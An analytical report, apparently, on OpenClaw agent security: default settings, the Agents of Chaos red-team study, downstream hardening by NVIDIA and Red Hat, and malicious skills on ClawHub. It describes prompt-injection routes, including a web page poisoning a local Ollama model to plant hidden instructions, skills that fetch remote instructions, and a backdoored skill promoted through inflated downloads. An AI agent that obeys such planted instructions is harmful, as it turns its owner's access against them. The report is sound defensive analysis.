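That calculation strongly favors the strict default, but it assumes that a setting protects everyone who leaves it on. Suppose the setting is command approvals, and 20% of the 100,000 users would choose to turn them on and read them properly. The loose default then leaves 80,000 unprotected. Now suppose the maintainers turn approvals on for everybody, and 60% of users turn them off because the prompts irritate them. That leaves 60,000 unprotected. If half of the remaining 40,000 click "approve" without reading, another 20,000 have no real protection. The strict default then also leaves 80,000 unprotected, and it gives many users a worse experience.

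The sandbox has no button to click without reading, so the second part of that loss mostly disappears. An operator can still share so many folders with a sandbox that it protects very little. But if the same 60% turned it off, reversing the default would reduce the unprotected total from 80,000 to 60,000. To choose between these outcomes in practice, the maintainers would need to know *a* and *b* for each setting. They could estimate these roughly from a survey or from volunteers who agree to share their settings.

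### Exposed Gateways and *Agents of Chaos*

Internet scans are one source of evidence about real installations. Services such as Shodan search the public internet for machines that respond, and anyone can use them to look for Gateways. The draft threat model includes this scanning and rates the remaining risk as medium, because scans can still find public Gateways even though the default setting is local-only.

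The number of installations counted as "exposed" depends heavily on the definition used. A scan might find a Gateway that shows a login page, one that requires no login, or one that runs an old version with a known flaw. A stranger might be able to take control of an agent through a Gateway with no login. A public login page doesn't give them that control, though it is still a risk worth removing. Any count that combines these cases will make the immediate danger look larger than it is. The count also depends on the date of the scan, because one from OpenClaw's first months would have found versions that the maintainers have since replaced many times.

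A high count would also be weak evidence against the network default, because a Gateway that a scanner can see has usually become visible after an operator, a hosting company or someone following a setup guide changed something. The count would show that people override a strict default when it stops them from doing something they want, such as using their agent from another device, which supports the maintainers' worry about strict settings. It would not be evidence about sandboxes or approvals, which a scanner normally can't see from outside.

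*Agents of Chaos*, a study from February 2026, came closer to testing what agents do. Twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents over two weeks. Steinberger recounts the study in *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*. He accepts that the researchers found "ugly failures" but objects to how they presented the results. He writes that they ran OpenClaw with guardrails disabled, broad access to commands and no sandbox, then described the results as what users get by default. According to him, the paper later briefly acknowledged that guardrails had been disabled, but the headlines did not change.

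His objection is partly right. A study that disables guardrails an ordinary user would have is a poor test of the default installation. The researchers also had many people interact with agents that OpenClaw designs for one trusted person each. Under OpenClaw's trust model, anyone who shares an agent also shares its tools, so some of the findings resulted from that design.

The missing sandbox, however, matches OpenClaw's current default, and the agents' broad access to commands is close to what a new user gets today. OpenClaw has changed too much since February for its current documentation to show how closely the agents matched the defaults then. To check, someone would have to compare the researchers' configuration with the version they installed.

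In any case, the study can't give a failure rate for OpenClaw users, because six agents are too few and twenty researchers trying to cause trouble are not typical contacts. It is better evidence that agents with wide powers can fail badly when several people can instruct them. That matters to the companies and families now setting up shared Gateways, however the study's configuration should be described.

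A more useful experiment would give the same tasks and attacks to three groups of agents, one with the shipped settings, one with the sandbox on and one with both the sandbox and approvals. It would record how much ordinary work each group finished and how often each failed. Neither the maintainers nor their critics could then blame the configuration, and the maintainers would learn how much a stricter default reduces the work agents finish. Steinberger may largely agree with the critics on the basic point, since he writes in the same post that nothing able to run tools, hold credentials and install plugins "is safe by default".

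### Defaults in a protocol

MCP's maintainers write a specification and don't ship an installation, so they have no sandbox to turn on or off. They come closest to setting a default when they choose between "must" and "should" in the specification. "Must" marks a requirement for compliance, and "should" marks a strong recommendation that a developer can set aside for a good reason.

Authorization, the process by which an application proves that it may use a server, is optional in the November 2025 version of the specification. Servers that people reach over the web should follow the specification's method. A server that does so must check that each access token, the digital pass an application presents, was meant for that server, and must not forward the token to another service. These strict rules protect a user only if the developer chose to include authorization.

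The specification also recommends that a server running on the user's own machine accept connections only from that machine. OpenClaw's maintainers made this the default in the Gateway's code, so every new installation has it. An MCP developer who ignores the recommendation can still produce a working server that accepts connections from the whole network.

Most developers use MCP's official code libraries, which do the routine work of connecting applications and servers, instead of building everything from the specification. For many users, the effective security default is therefore whatever the library does when a developer gives it no instructions. If a library performs a check automatically, thousands of products get it without their developers having to think about it. Developers can omit a check that the library leaves to them, even when the specification marks it as a "must".

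An application can start an MCP server on the user's computer by running a command from its settings, usually with all the privileges of the user's account. A 2026 dispute concerned whether the protocol and its libraries should restrict those commands or leave that to each application's developer.

The argument for leaving the libraries unchanged is that the feature exists to run programs. Local servers come in many forms, and a library can't determine which commands a user wants. A list of permitted programs would block legitimate servers and might still allow a permitted program to run with harmful instructions. An application's developer knows where the command came from and can ask the user about it.

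The argument for changing the default is that developers get this wrong, and the same mistake can then appear in many products. The library will run a command whether the user typed it or it came from a less trustworthy source, such as a downloaded settings file or an agent that has read a web page. A safer default in a few official libraries would reach far more users than advising each developer separately.

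MCP's security guidance takes a middle position. An application that offers to install a local server with one click must first show the user the exact command and get consent, and it should run the server in a sandbox with few privileges. The consent rule has the same weakness as OpenClaw's approvals, because a beginner who wants the tool to work will probably approve a command they don't understand. The sandbox would help that person more, but the guidance only recommends it, so developers may leave it out.

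MCP's and OpenClaw's defaults both apply when someone adds a local MCP server to OpenClaw. MCP's maintainers can recommend sandboxing the server, but OpenClaw's maintainers decide how OpenClaw starts it, and the operator decides whether to install it.

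## Keeping settings safe when companies build on the platform

A company that builds on OpenClaw can change any of its defaults, so a buyer who knows only that a product contains OpenClaw knows little about how safe its settings are. Three settings show how much products can differ from the original project: the sandbox, outbound network access (which outside computers the agent can contact) and credential storage (where the platform keeps passwords and keys).

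The three work together against the kind of password theft described earlier. Even if the sandbox fails to keep the agent away from the password file, a network rule may stop it from contacting the thief's server. If the platform stores credentials where the agent can't read them, the agent may not find a password at all.

### Three settings in six versions

In upstream OpenClaw the sandbox is off, and commands that run on the host computer can contact any site the computer can. In August 2026 the maintainers added an optional list of permitted destinations. According to OpenClaw's overview for evaluators, the list covers only programs that cooperate with it, so a program that opens its own connection can bypass it. OpenClaw keeps credentials in a database file that only the owner's user account can open. This keeps out other users of the computer but, according to OpenClaw's notes on secrets,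 does not stop an agent that runs commands on the host.

| Version | Sandbox | Outbound network access | Credential storage | Who set these values | Can the operator loosen them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw (upstream) | Off | Open for commands on the host, none for sandboxed commands | Restricted file on the Gateway's machine | OpenClaw's maintainers | Yes |
| NVIDIA NemoClaw | On | Blocked unless listed or approved; a "Personal" option opens web ports | Outside the sandbox; the agent sees placeholders | NVIDIA | Network rules at any time, file and process limits only by recreating the sandbox |
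| Tank OS | On (containers without administrator rights) | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Sally O'Malley of Red Hat | Unconfirmed |
| Red Hat Developer Sandbox | On (restricted containers in a separate project) | Unconfirmed | Designed to keep keys from the AI process | Red Hat | Unconfirmed |
| Microsoft Scout | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Microsoft | Unconfirmed |
| OpenClaw Enterprise | Included and replaceable; default unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | The OpenClaw Foundation and its partners | The sandbox is replaceable; the rest is unconfirmed |

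A protection marked "unconfirmed" may still be present and on. Microsoft may well document all three settings for Scout, but OpenClaw's defaults are not a reliable guide to them because Microsoft can change each one. An organisation considering Scout should ask Microsoft for the three values and the name of the component that enforces each.

### NVIDIA's NemoClaw and OpenShell

NVIDIA launched NemoClaw in March 2026 as an early preview. The Next Web's *Nvidia turns OpenClaw into an enterprise platform with NemoClaw* reported that NVIDIA called it alpha-stage software and told developers to expect rough edges. NemoClaw installs OpenClaw, or another agent such as Hermes, inside NVIDIA's sandbox program, OpenShell. It supplies most of the settings, and OpenShell enforces them.

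NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs* describes how OpenShell enforces network rules. When the agent tries to contact an outside computer, OpenShell checks both the destination and the program making the request. Under the rules for GitHub, for example, only the program "git" may connect to github.com. If an attacker replaces that program while the sandbox is running, OpenShell detects the change in its digital fingerprint and refuses the connection. If a destination is not on the allowed list, OpenShell blocks the request and asks the operator for approval. An approval lasts until the operator destroys and recreates the sandbox.

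In April, NemoClaw's default list of permitted destinations included GitHub, Telegram, the ClawHub registry and npm, a public library of JavaScript code, according to NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026). Each is useful to an agent, but an agent that can post to Telegram can also post a stolen file there. NVIDIA therefore treats every permitted destination as a place data could leak to.

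NemoClaw's "Personal" tier is much looser. It lets every program in the sandbox contact almost any address through ports 80 and 443, the usual web ports, without another prompt. NVIDIA recommends it only for trusted personal work. The sandbox still limits files and processes, but it does little to stop an agent from sending out anything it can read. An adopter therefore needs to know which tier the installer selected.

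NVIDIA has also changed where NemoClaw keeps credentials. An early version of NVIDIA's *Credential Storage* says they are kept in an unencrypted file on the operator's computer. NemoClaw now registers new credentials with OpenShell's gateway (a separate program from OpenClaw's Gateway), which inserts them into requests as they leave the sandbox. The current *Credential Storage* says an upgraded installation can keep its old unencrypted entries until NemoClaw has verified the move, so two people with the same version could have their credentials in different places.

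NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Enterprise Readiness and Admin Capability Guidance* says that the network rules don't apply if the agent starts outside NemoClaw's managed route, and that some file restrictions are weaker on older versions of Linux. It describes NemoClaw as "not a hardened, multi-tenant enterprise control plane". NemoClaw assumes one trusted operator per computer, much as OpenClaw assumes one trusted operator per Gateway.

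### Red Hat's deployments

One of Red Hat's approaches is Tank OS, a free tool by Sally O'Malley, a Red Hat engineer and OpenClaw maintainer. It runs OpenClaw in containers without administrator rights (*Red Hat’s Tank OS makes OpenClaw safer in enterprise*). If an agent breaks out of its container, it should have only an ordinary user's powers over the computer. As a maintainer, O'Malley can also take problems she finds in Tank OS directly to the OpenClaw project, which could help people who never install Tank OS.

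Red Hat's Developer Sandbox is a hosted service for trying out OpenShift, the company's system for running software in containers. OpenShift already separated users from one another and denied their programs administrator rights. But Red Hat (2026) found that this didn't separate an agent from the programs that supported it, including those that handled its user's keys. Its engineers therefore treated the agent, OpenClaw, as untrusted and put it in a separate project with a firm boundary. They wanted a user's key to reach the model provider without the AI process having access to it.

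Red Hat's commercial platform, Red Hat AI, is meant to work with any agent. Red Hat adds isolation, identity checks and tool controls around OpenClaw without editing its code. For example, its MCP Gateway limits an agent to the tools its access token allows, regardless of the prompt. A hostile email therefore can't give the agent access to another tool, but it could still cause the agent to misuse a permitted one, such as by sending the wrong file from a mail account it is allowed to use.

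Leaving OpenClaw's code unchanged makes upgrades easier, because Red Hat doesn't have to reapply its own edits to each release. But adopters have to check which protections are ready. When Red Hat described this design, the MCP Gateway was a developer preview, and the system for giving each agent a verifiable identity was still planned.

The integrators also build on one another. Red Hat says that NVIDIA's OpenShell can serve as the agent sandbox on Red Hat AI. A customer could then have an agent from the OpenClaw Foundation, a sandbox from NVIDIA and a platform from Red Hat. If a network rule failed, any of the three, or the customer, could be at fault. NVIDIA's guidance makes responsibility clearer by listing who is responsible for each part of NemoClaw. For example, OpenShell enforces the network policy, while the operator is responsible for any destination they have approved.

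### OpenClaw Enterprise

OpenClaw Enterprise (OCE) is the Foundation's project for companies that want to run many agents for many people. Lin (2026) announced it on 29 September in *OpenClaw Enterprise*. It began at OpenAI, which donated it to the Foundation, and Red Hat and NVIDIA have since helped develop it. Lin explains the project by saying that most organisations' IT departments ban platforms like OpenClaw because they lack a common standard for security and governance. Lin gives no figures, but the claim is plausible given the defaults described earlier.

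OCE is a control plane, a central system from which administrators create, configure and monitor agents. An organisation runs it on its own computers using Kubernetes, a common system for managing containers across many machines. Lin promises support for several tenants (separate groups such as departments or customers) with "hard security boundaries", which goes well beyond what one OpenClaw Gateway offers. For example, an accounting firm's payroll and reception departments could in principle share the system without having to trust each other.

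Lin also lists sandboxing, reviews by a language model, detailed permissions and records for auditors. Goodtech's *OpenClaw Enterprise* (2026) describes an unalterable log of every tool call. Adopters should test that claim before relying on the log for compliance, because Lin promises only "auditability" in the announcement.

It is less clear how OCE separates its tenants, or whether it uses the design proposed in RFC 0027. That proposal would give each tenant its own gateway and its own section of a Kubernetes cluster, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Is Going Enterprise (RFC 27) + Redis Agent File System* (2026). This would fit OpenClaw's existing trust model, since people who don't trust one another would never share a gateway.

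By early December, neither version 1.0 nor the security architecture seems to have appeared. Version 1.0 is not late yet, because Lin promised it for later this year. Lin promised the architecture "in the coming weeks" more than nine weeks ago. The architecture matters more to anyone assessing OCE now, since it was supposed to show how the protections work together. In the meantime, the Foundation considers OCE suitable for internal trials, and Red Hat and OpenAI are running some.

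The announcement quotes an OpenAI engineer, RJ Marsan, on an internal agent called Androidclaw, which can trace a bug in an app, write a fix and merge it into the code. His account is good evidence that a company may want to give an agent a lot of power. But he describes how useful Androidclaw is, not what happens when someone attacks it, so his account doesn't show that OCE can contain such an agent.

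OCE also partly conflicts with OpenClaw's documentation, in which the maintainers write that "there is no enterprise edition". As a claim about licensing, this still holds, because OCE has the same permissive MIT licence as OpenClaw and Lin says it will always be free. But the maintainers also mean that one product serves both a laptop and a hardened team deployment, "with configuration as the only difference". That is now hard to defend, because OCE has its own code repository and documentation, and it promises tenant boundaries that no setting can add to a single Gateway. The maintainers last reviewed that page's sources in August, a month before the announcement, so the page may simply be out of date.

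### Who guarantees a default when its parts can be swapped

Lin says that organisations will be able to replace OCE's harness, model and sandbox with other companies' products or their own. This keeps them from depending on one supplier, but it also makes a default harder to guarantee, because a default depends on both a value in a settings file and the program that acts on it. If an administrator replaces the sandbox, the setting may still be "on" in the file while the new sandbox allows network connections that the old one blocked.

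Kubernetes has had this problem for years. An administrator can write a rule to block a program's network traffic, and Kubernetes will accept the rule even if the installed network component cannot enforce it. The rule then does nothing, and the administrator may never see an error.

The Foundation can guarantee the default setting OCE ships with, and the maker of a sandbox can guarantee how it behaves when configured correctly, but neither can guarantee a combination they have never tested. In practice, that guarantee has to come from whoever assembled the parts, often an integrator and sometimes the adopter's own IT department.

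The Foundation could make that job much easier by publishing tests that every replacement sandbox must pass. Each test would try something the default forbids, such as reading another tenant's files, and OCE could block startup if the sandbox failed. Without such tests, "sandbox on by default" could mean something different in every installation. The tests would fit naturally in the promised architecture.

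### When another company's harness runs inside OpenClaw

Operators can already swap the harness in ordinary OpenClaw. AI companies increasingly train and test their models inside their own harnesses, so OpenClaw's maintainers let operators use those harnesses as plugins. Plugins can run OpenAI's coding agent Codex, GitHub Copilot's harness, or Anthropic's Claude Code.

According to OpenClaw's overview, Codex runs its own work loop and has its own approval rules, while OpenClaw keeps control of chat channels, sessions, policy and stored state. OpenClaw also makes its tools available to Codex. An action could therefore fall under Codex's approval rules, OpenClaw's policy or both, and the overview gives no rule for resolving conflicts between them.

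For example, an operator might set OpenClaw to require approval for any unlisted command, while Codex's settings allow it to edit the project folder freely. If Codex then tries to delete part of that folder with an OpenClaw tool, OpenClaw is well placed to hold the command back. If Codex uses its own tool, OpenClaw's rule will help only if the plugin passes it on to Codex. Conversely, Codex could request permission when OpenClaw's settings skip approvals, and the plugin would have to either forward the request to a person or answer it on that person's behalf.

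The safest rule would be to stop an action if either program refuses it. An integrator can promise customers this only after testing it with each harness, because the three plugins connect to their harnesses in different ways.

The harness can also change from one task to the next. If an operator sets OpenClaw's built-in loop as a fallback, a task meant for Codex might run under OpenClaw's own approval settings, which are off by default. The maintainers advise people to inspect the completed run when it matters which harness did the work. The agent has already acted by then, so an operator who depends on Codex's approvals would do better to have no fallback.

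If something goes wrong, OpenAI can answer for how Codex's approvals behave, and OpenClaw's maintainers can answer for the plugin that connects Codex to OpenClaw. A customer who bought the combination from an integrator will reasonably expect the integrator to find out which part failed, whether or not the law requires it.

### CVE-2026-65105, a flaw in NemoClaw's setup

An integrator can also introduce a weakness that upstream never had. Operators who don't want to send prompts to an outside company can run NemoClaw with Ollama, a free program that runs models on their own computer. Ollama doesn't require a password. It normally accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, and much of its safety depends on that.

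The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) reports that the security company Oasis Security found that NemoClaw, in some setups, started Ollama so that it accepted connections from the whole network. On Windows, NVIDIA did this to let the sandboxed agent reach the model. Oasis showed that a malicious web page, opened in a browser on the same computer, could then reach Ollama and change how it prepared text for the model, adding the attacker's hidden instructions to every conversation from then on.

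The attacker took over the agent without breaking the sandbox. The agent kept its legitimate access to mail, files or code but followed the attacker's instructions. As Oasis put it, "taking over the agent takes over its access and tools". Turning on OpenClaw's own sandbox would not have helped either, since the attack reached the model from outside.

The fault was mainly in NVIDIA's configuration. Ollama's developers had added a check against this kind of web page in 2024, but the check doesn't run when someone opens Ollama to the network. The developers share a little of the responsibility because their guide to NemoClaw recommends the open setting in some cases.

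NVIDIA published a fix for CVE-2026-65105 on 25 August and rated the flaw 8.1 out of 10, according to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026). Nobody had reported a real attack by that date. The published details don't quite agree. eSecurity Planet treats the CVE as the flaw that Oasis found, and lists version 0.0.25 as both affected and fixed. But The Hacker News reported that the Oasis finding had no CVE number, that version 0.0.35 fixed it on macOS and Linux, and that Windows users got only a warning. NVIDIA's rating also assumes an attacker on a nearby network and no action by the user, whereas the Oasis attack needs someone to open a web page.

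Most likely, attackers could exploit one carelessly chosen setting in more than one way, and NVIDIA blocked them at different times. An operator can't tell from the version number whether an installation is fully fixed. eSecurity Planet sensibly recommends checking that the installed code contains the specific fix, and Windows users should also check whether other computers can reach Ollama.

OpenShell, the part that enforces NemoClaw's sandbox, had worse flaws that month. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA「NemoClaw」「OpenShell」に複数脆弱性* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's August update addressed 18 flaws across the two programs. NVIDIA rated two in OpenShell at 9.9, and one of those let an attacker escape the sandbox. Operators of a hardened version therefore have a second set of security updates to install, though these flaws don't make NemoClaw less safe than OpenClaw with no sandbox, where an attacker has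 no barrier to get past.

### Hardening downstream or changing the default upstream

The best argument for leaving strict settings to integrators is that they know their customers. NVIDIA can require a container program and Red Hat can rely on OpenShift, but OpenClaw's maintainers have to support a beginner's old laptop as well. A strict setting that breaks something also affects fewer people if an integrator applies it than if OpenClaw makes it the default for everyone.

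The upstream project can help integrators without changing any defaults if it builds protections that are easy to turn on. Franzen (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*, says version 2.0 adds stronger sandboxing, role-based permissions and better handling of secrets. An integrator can turn these on instead of writing its own, so there is less new code that could contain mistakes.

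But downstream hardening doesn't protect people who stay with the original, and they probably include most beginners. Updates can also take longer to reach people who use a downstream version. NVIDIA tells NemoClaw users not to update OpenClaw inside the sandbox, because each NemoClaw image is built with a specific version of the agent. When OpenClaw's maintainers fix a flaw, those users have to wait for NVIDIA to include the fix and then rebuild their sandboxes.

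MongoDB, a widely used database program, is a useful precedent. From version 2.6, released in 2014, its official Linux packages accepted connections only from the local machine by default. The main program did not have this default until version 3.6 in late 2017, so people who installed it another way could still get a database open to the network. In January 2017, attackers wiped tens of thousands of exposed MongoDB databases and demanded ransoms. Changing the main program earlier would not have protected every database, since some owners ran old versions or had opened their databases on purpose. But by then the developers had tried the safer setting in their packages for almost three years, and many users could have had it sooner.

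OpenClaw's maintainers have already applied that lesson to the Gateway, which is local-only for everyone. The sandbox is a harder case because it has drawbacks for beginners, while restricting a database to one machine has none for most of them. The MongoDB case is therefore a good argument for quickly moving a proven setting with few drawbacks upstream, but a weaker one for turning on every protection NVIDIA has built.

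NVIDIA may have some evidence of how operators would react to a strict default in OpenClaw. By default, NemoClaw sends NVIDIA usage data that includes some configuration choices but no conversations or credentials. If the data shows how many operators pick a looser tier, NVIDIA could give OpenClaw's maintainers a rough estimate of how many would loosen a strict default. The share among OpenClaw users is likely to be higher, because people who choose NemoClaw probably care more about security than the average OpenClaw user.

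The upstream project could reasonably adopt any protection that works on nearly every computer and rarely interrupts users, while integrators add those that depend on particular infrastructure. By that standard, blocking outbound connections to unlisted sites should probably remain with integrators for now, because a personal agent that asked about every new website would be tiresome. Keeping credentials out of the agent's reach is a better candidate for upstream, because users hardly notice it when it works.

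### Checks after each upstream release

An integrator can't assume that its settings have survived an upgrade. The following checks cover the failures described above.

1. **Compare the defaults.** Install the old and new versions of OpenClaw on clean machines, list every setting and look for differences. The release notes may mention a changed default only briefly, as with the wider access to other agents' conversations in version 2026.9.2.

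2. **Try to break each rule.** From inside the agent, attempt to open a forbidden file, contact an unlisted site and find a fake password planted for the test. A setting that reads "on" is not enough, especially if someone has replaced the sandbox.

3. **Scan for open connections from another computer.** Include everything the integrator has added, such as model servers and dashboards. This would have exposed NemoClaw's Ollama problem without any knowledge of the attack.

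4. **Upgrade an old installation as well as a new one.** Look for unencrypted keys and approvals left over from earlier versions. OpenClaw has upgrade tests that start from previously published releases, and an integrator can rerun them with its own changes included.

5. **Test every harness on offer.** Give each one a command that only OpenClaw's rules forbid, then one that only the harness's rules forbid. Record which program stopped it, and repeat the test with the fallback harness.

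6. **Run OpenClaw's own audits.** Use the "--deep" option of "openclaw security audit", and add "openclaw secrets audit --check", which looks for exposed credentials. Neither can be expected to know about parts that the integrator added.

7. **Confirm that security fixes are in the shipped code.** Look for the specific correction, since a version number can be ambiguous. If a fix is missing, tell customers how long they will have to wait and what to turn off until it arrives.

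## Deciding who vets skills and plugins

An integrator can test every setting in its version of OpenClaw and still lose control of an installation when someone adds a skill. Skills instruct the agent, while plugins can act without going through the model. Developers can publish both on ClawHub, where OpenClaw's maintainers set the rules.

### From publication to withdrawal

| Step | Who decides | What happens by default |
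|---|---|---|
| Publication | The author | Anyone with an eligible account can submit an add-on |
| Scanning | ClawHub's maintainers choose the scanners; NVIDIA and Tencent supply two of them | Scans start automatically |
| Verdict | ClawScan, ClawHub's review system, which uses an AI model; moderators can correct mistakes | The verdict applies to one version |
| Installation | The operator, but ClawHub refuses releases it has quarantined as malicious | An unfinished scan can allow installation with a warning |
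| Update | The author decides what changes, and the operator decides whether to accept it | The new version needs its own verdict |
| Withdrawal | ClawHub's moderators, with automatic rules for some bans | The listing disappears, but installed copies probably remain |

In February, Snyk (2026), a company that sells security scanners, noted that an author needed only a text file of instructions and a week-old GitHub account to publish a skill. That month OpenClaw began checking skills with VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service. The scan started after the author had published the skill, and a "benign" result approved it automatically.

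ClawScan now gives the verdict by comparing what an add-on claims to do with what its files and instructions actually do, so a powerful skill can pass if it is open about its powers. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), a study by employees of the Foundation and NVIDIA, gives some examples. A skill that copies meeting notes using its owner's login got a clean verdict because it described this openly. A television remote by a known OpenClaw maintainer got "suspicious" because it also took commands through Telegram without properly disclosing it. A web-browsing skill got "malicious" for promoting ways around CAPTCHAs and other bot checks, though it might never harm the person who installed it. A count of "malicious" skills on ClawHub can therefore include some that don't attack their users.

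According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, a finished audit normally ends in Pass, Review, Warn or Malicious. ClawHub also shows a risk level, which describes how much power the add-on would have when used as intended.

It is less clear whether an operator can install something before the audit ends. In June, OpenClaw announced that every skill passes its checks before publication. But OpenClaw's overview for evaluators, which the maintainers last reviewed in August, says a pending or out-of-date scan "can allow installation with a warning". The overview is the safer guide because it is more recent and OpenClaw admits a weakness there. Audits also sometimes stall, and the maintainers have built a diagnostic test around a skill whose review had timed out. Making people wait would be a better default for a first installation, because a warning that the scan hasn't finished doesn't help them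 judge whether the skill is safe. However, they shouldn't have to wait by default for an update that fixes a dangerous flaw.

ClawHub's verdict doesn't limit what people install from elsewhere. Plugins can come from GitHub, a private registry or a file someone sends, and OpenClaw defends this by saying that users own their machines. The command "openclaw skills verify" retrieves ClawHub's record for an installed skill, but it doesn't check whether the files on the computer have changed since.

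Plugins need more caution than skills. A native plugin runs inside OpenClaw's main process without a sandbox, so turning on the agent's sandbox doesn't contain it. The plugin may be able to reach credentials that the Gateway keeps from the agent. Operators can restrict plugins to an approved list, pin their versions, and add a rule that blocks unwanted installations. The maintainers say that Hermes Agent also requires its users to trust the native plugins they install.

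Updates give attackers another opportunity. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported in August that attackers had cloned skills and later added code to steal credentials. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads. ClawHub gives each version its own verdict, which helps, but some skills' behavior can change without a new version. Snyk's *Technical Report* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii et al., 2026) found that 2.9% of ClawHub skills relied on outside addresses whose content could control the agent while it ran. One, for the AI-agent social network Moltbook, told agents to fetch new instructions from its website every few hours. Whoever ran the site could have redirected all of those agents, and a scan of the published skill could not have ruled that out.

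When someone reports a bad listing, moderators can hide it, quarantine it or ban its author. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* says ClawHub also checks for abusive publishers every day, and can automatically warn and then ban them. Only an administrator can reverse a ban, according to OpenClaw's instructions for moderators. If an honest author's skill has a security flaw, ClawHub tells whoever reports it to contact the author, because it doesn't repair other people's code. These powers apply to listings and accounts, so an operator should assume that a withdrawn skill stays on any computer where it was installed until someone removes it.

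### How common malicious skills are

The first alarming counts came in February. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reported hundreds of actively malicious OpenClaw skills. The security company Koi Research audited 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, then raised the total to 824 as the registry grew. Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw* quoted a security executive who put the total at more than 820 of roughly 10,700 skills. The number had more than doubled, but the malicious share had fallen from about 12% to 8%.

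The largest study to confirm malicious behaviour, *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), found a much lower rate. It started with 98,380 skills and found 157 whose behaviour confirmed they were malicious. Its collection was far larger than ClawHub was in February, so most of the skills must have come from other catalogues.

| Study | Sample | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
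| Koi Research | 2,857 ClawHub skills | Skills its audit judged malicious | 341 (11.9%) |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 skills, mostly from ClawHub | Malicious content that a person confirmed | 76 (1.9%) |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | The same skills | Any security issue, however minor | 1,467 (36.8%) |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 skills | Malicious behaviour confirmed in testing | 157 (0.16%) |
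| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 ClawHub skills on 31 May | An automated "malicious" verdict | 206 (0.3%) |
| Koc and colleagues | The same skills | An automated "suspicious" verdict | 25,504 (37.8%) |

The confirmed figures are minimums. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues did not have time to review every skill their scanner flagged, and studies of behaviour can miss a skill that behaves well during testing. The fall from Koi's 12% to 0.3% on ClawHub in May probably reflects removals and rapid growth as well as stricter definitions, so it doesn't reliably measure improvement.

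Snyk's scanner detected prompt injection in 2.6% of ClawHub skills, according to both its blog post and its technical report. The popular claim that 36% of skills contain prompt injections comes from the post's headline and is wrong. The 36.8% figure covers every kind of issue the scanner could find, including careless handling of passwords and simply reading public web pages. Among the 76 skills that researchers had confirmed as malicious, 91% contained prompt injection, which may have added to the confusion. The headline also labels the 1,467 skills with any issue "1467 Malicious Payloads". Another figure in the post seems to be wrong too. The post says 10.9% of ClawHub skills contain hardcoded secrets such as passwords, while the report gives 0.7% for secrets and 10.9% for suspicious downloads.

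Snyk also told readers that a skill they had installed in the past month had a 13% chance of containing a critical flaw, which would be true only if people picked skills at random. The same researchers found no critical issues in the 100 most used skills on skills.sh, another catalogue. But popularity isn't a reliable guide, because attackers can inflate download counts. Jamieson O'Reilly, now OpenClaw's security adviser, showed this by artificially promoting a skill with a back door, which many people then downloaded. ClawHub still lists downloads and stars among the signals to check before installing.

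A few attackers account for much of the problem. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, one actor was behind 54.1% of the malicious activity. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from public ClawHub repositories, and 607 of them used the same trick, a harmless-looking task that required the user or agent to first install a fake helper program. An operator who refuses skills with unexplained downloads would avoid most of that collection, but attackers can change their methods once the trick stops working.

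### What a partner's scan commits the partner to

OpenClaw and NVIDIA announced their collaboration at the start of June. *OpenClaw adds NVIDIA SkillSpector to ClawHub checks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported two additions to ClawHub. A Skill Card shows users who published a skill, what it does and where it came from, and ClawHub checks this information itself. SkillSpector scans skills for hidden instructions, excessive permissions and differences between a skill's stated purpose and its behaviour.

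SkillSpector finds different problems from a virus scanner. In the May data, it flagged nearly half of all skills but only 14 of the 206 with a malicious verdict, while VirusTotal flagged 150 of those 206. SkillSpector, VirusTotal and ClawHub's own search for dangerous code patterns rarely flagged the same skills. Of the skills flagged by at least one of the three, 81.9% were flagged by only one. ClawScan also classified 50 skills as malicious that no scanner had flagged, based on their origin, descriptions and moderation records.

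Koc and colleagues conclude that a registry needs several kinds of scan, and the data support this conclusion. The data can't show that ClawScan combines the scan results correctly, because ClawScan's own verdicts are the standard of comparison. An OpenAI model produced nearly all of these verdicts, and SkillSpector also relies partly on a language model, so ClawScan and SkillSpector may agree because they make similar mistakes.

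By late November, ClawHub's description of its audits no longer listed VirusTotal. An earlier version of OpenClaw's audit guide had already reduced it to supporting information ("telemetry"), and the August overview still mentioned its results. The maintainers may have replaced VirusTotal with something equally good or still run it in the background. But it had flagged nearly three-quarters of the skills that received a malicious verdict in May, so they should publish a comparison showing that the current scanners catch the same malware.

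Tencent now supplies a scanner called A.I.G, which checks the instructions in skills for known patterns of weakness. Like SkillSpector, it provides evidence for ClawScan but cannot block an installation by itself. NVIDIA's or Tencent's name on an audit page means only that the company's tool examined the skill, though many users will probably read the name as an endorsement.

The published descriptions don't commit either company to a level of accuracy, a deadline for repairs or any help for someone harmed by a skill that passed, though private agreements may go further. The A.I.G scanner could not inspect Python bytecode, a compiled form of code that people can't easily read, so ClawHub rejected every skill that contained such files until Tencent supplied a fix. This was a sensible precaution, but without a public commitment, the registry and honest authors had to deal with a gap in a partner's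 tool.

Tencent has made a larger commitment. According to OpenClaw, it provides full-time maintainers for security, stability and ClawHub, and a direct line to its internal security team for sharing vulnerabilities. Those maintainers can fix problems in the registry itself. For the scanners, a short public agreement with each partner would help more than adding another partner. It could state how quickly the partner will fix a gap in what its scanner detects, how it will warn ClawHub about one, and how much notice it will give before withdrawing the tool.

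### False alarms and the missing error rate

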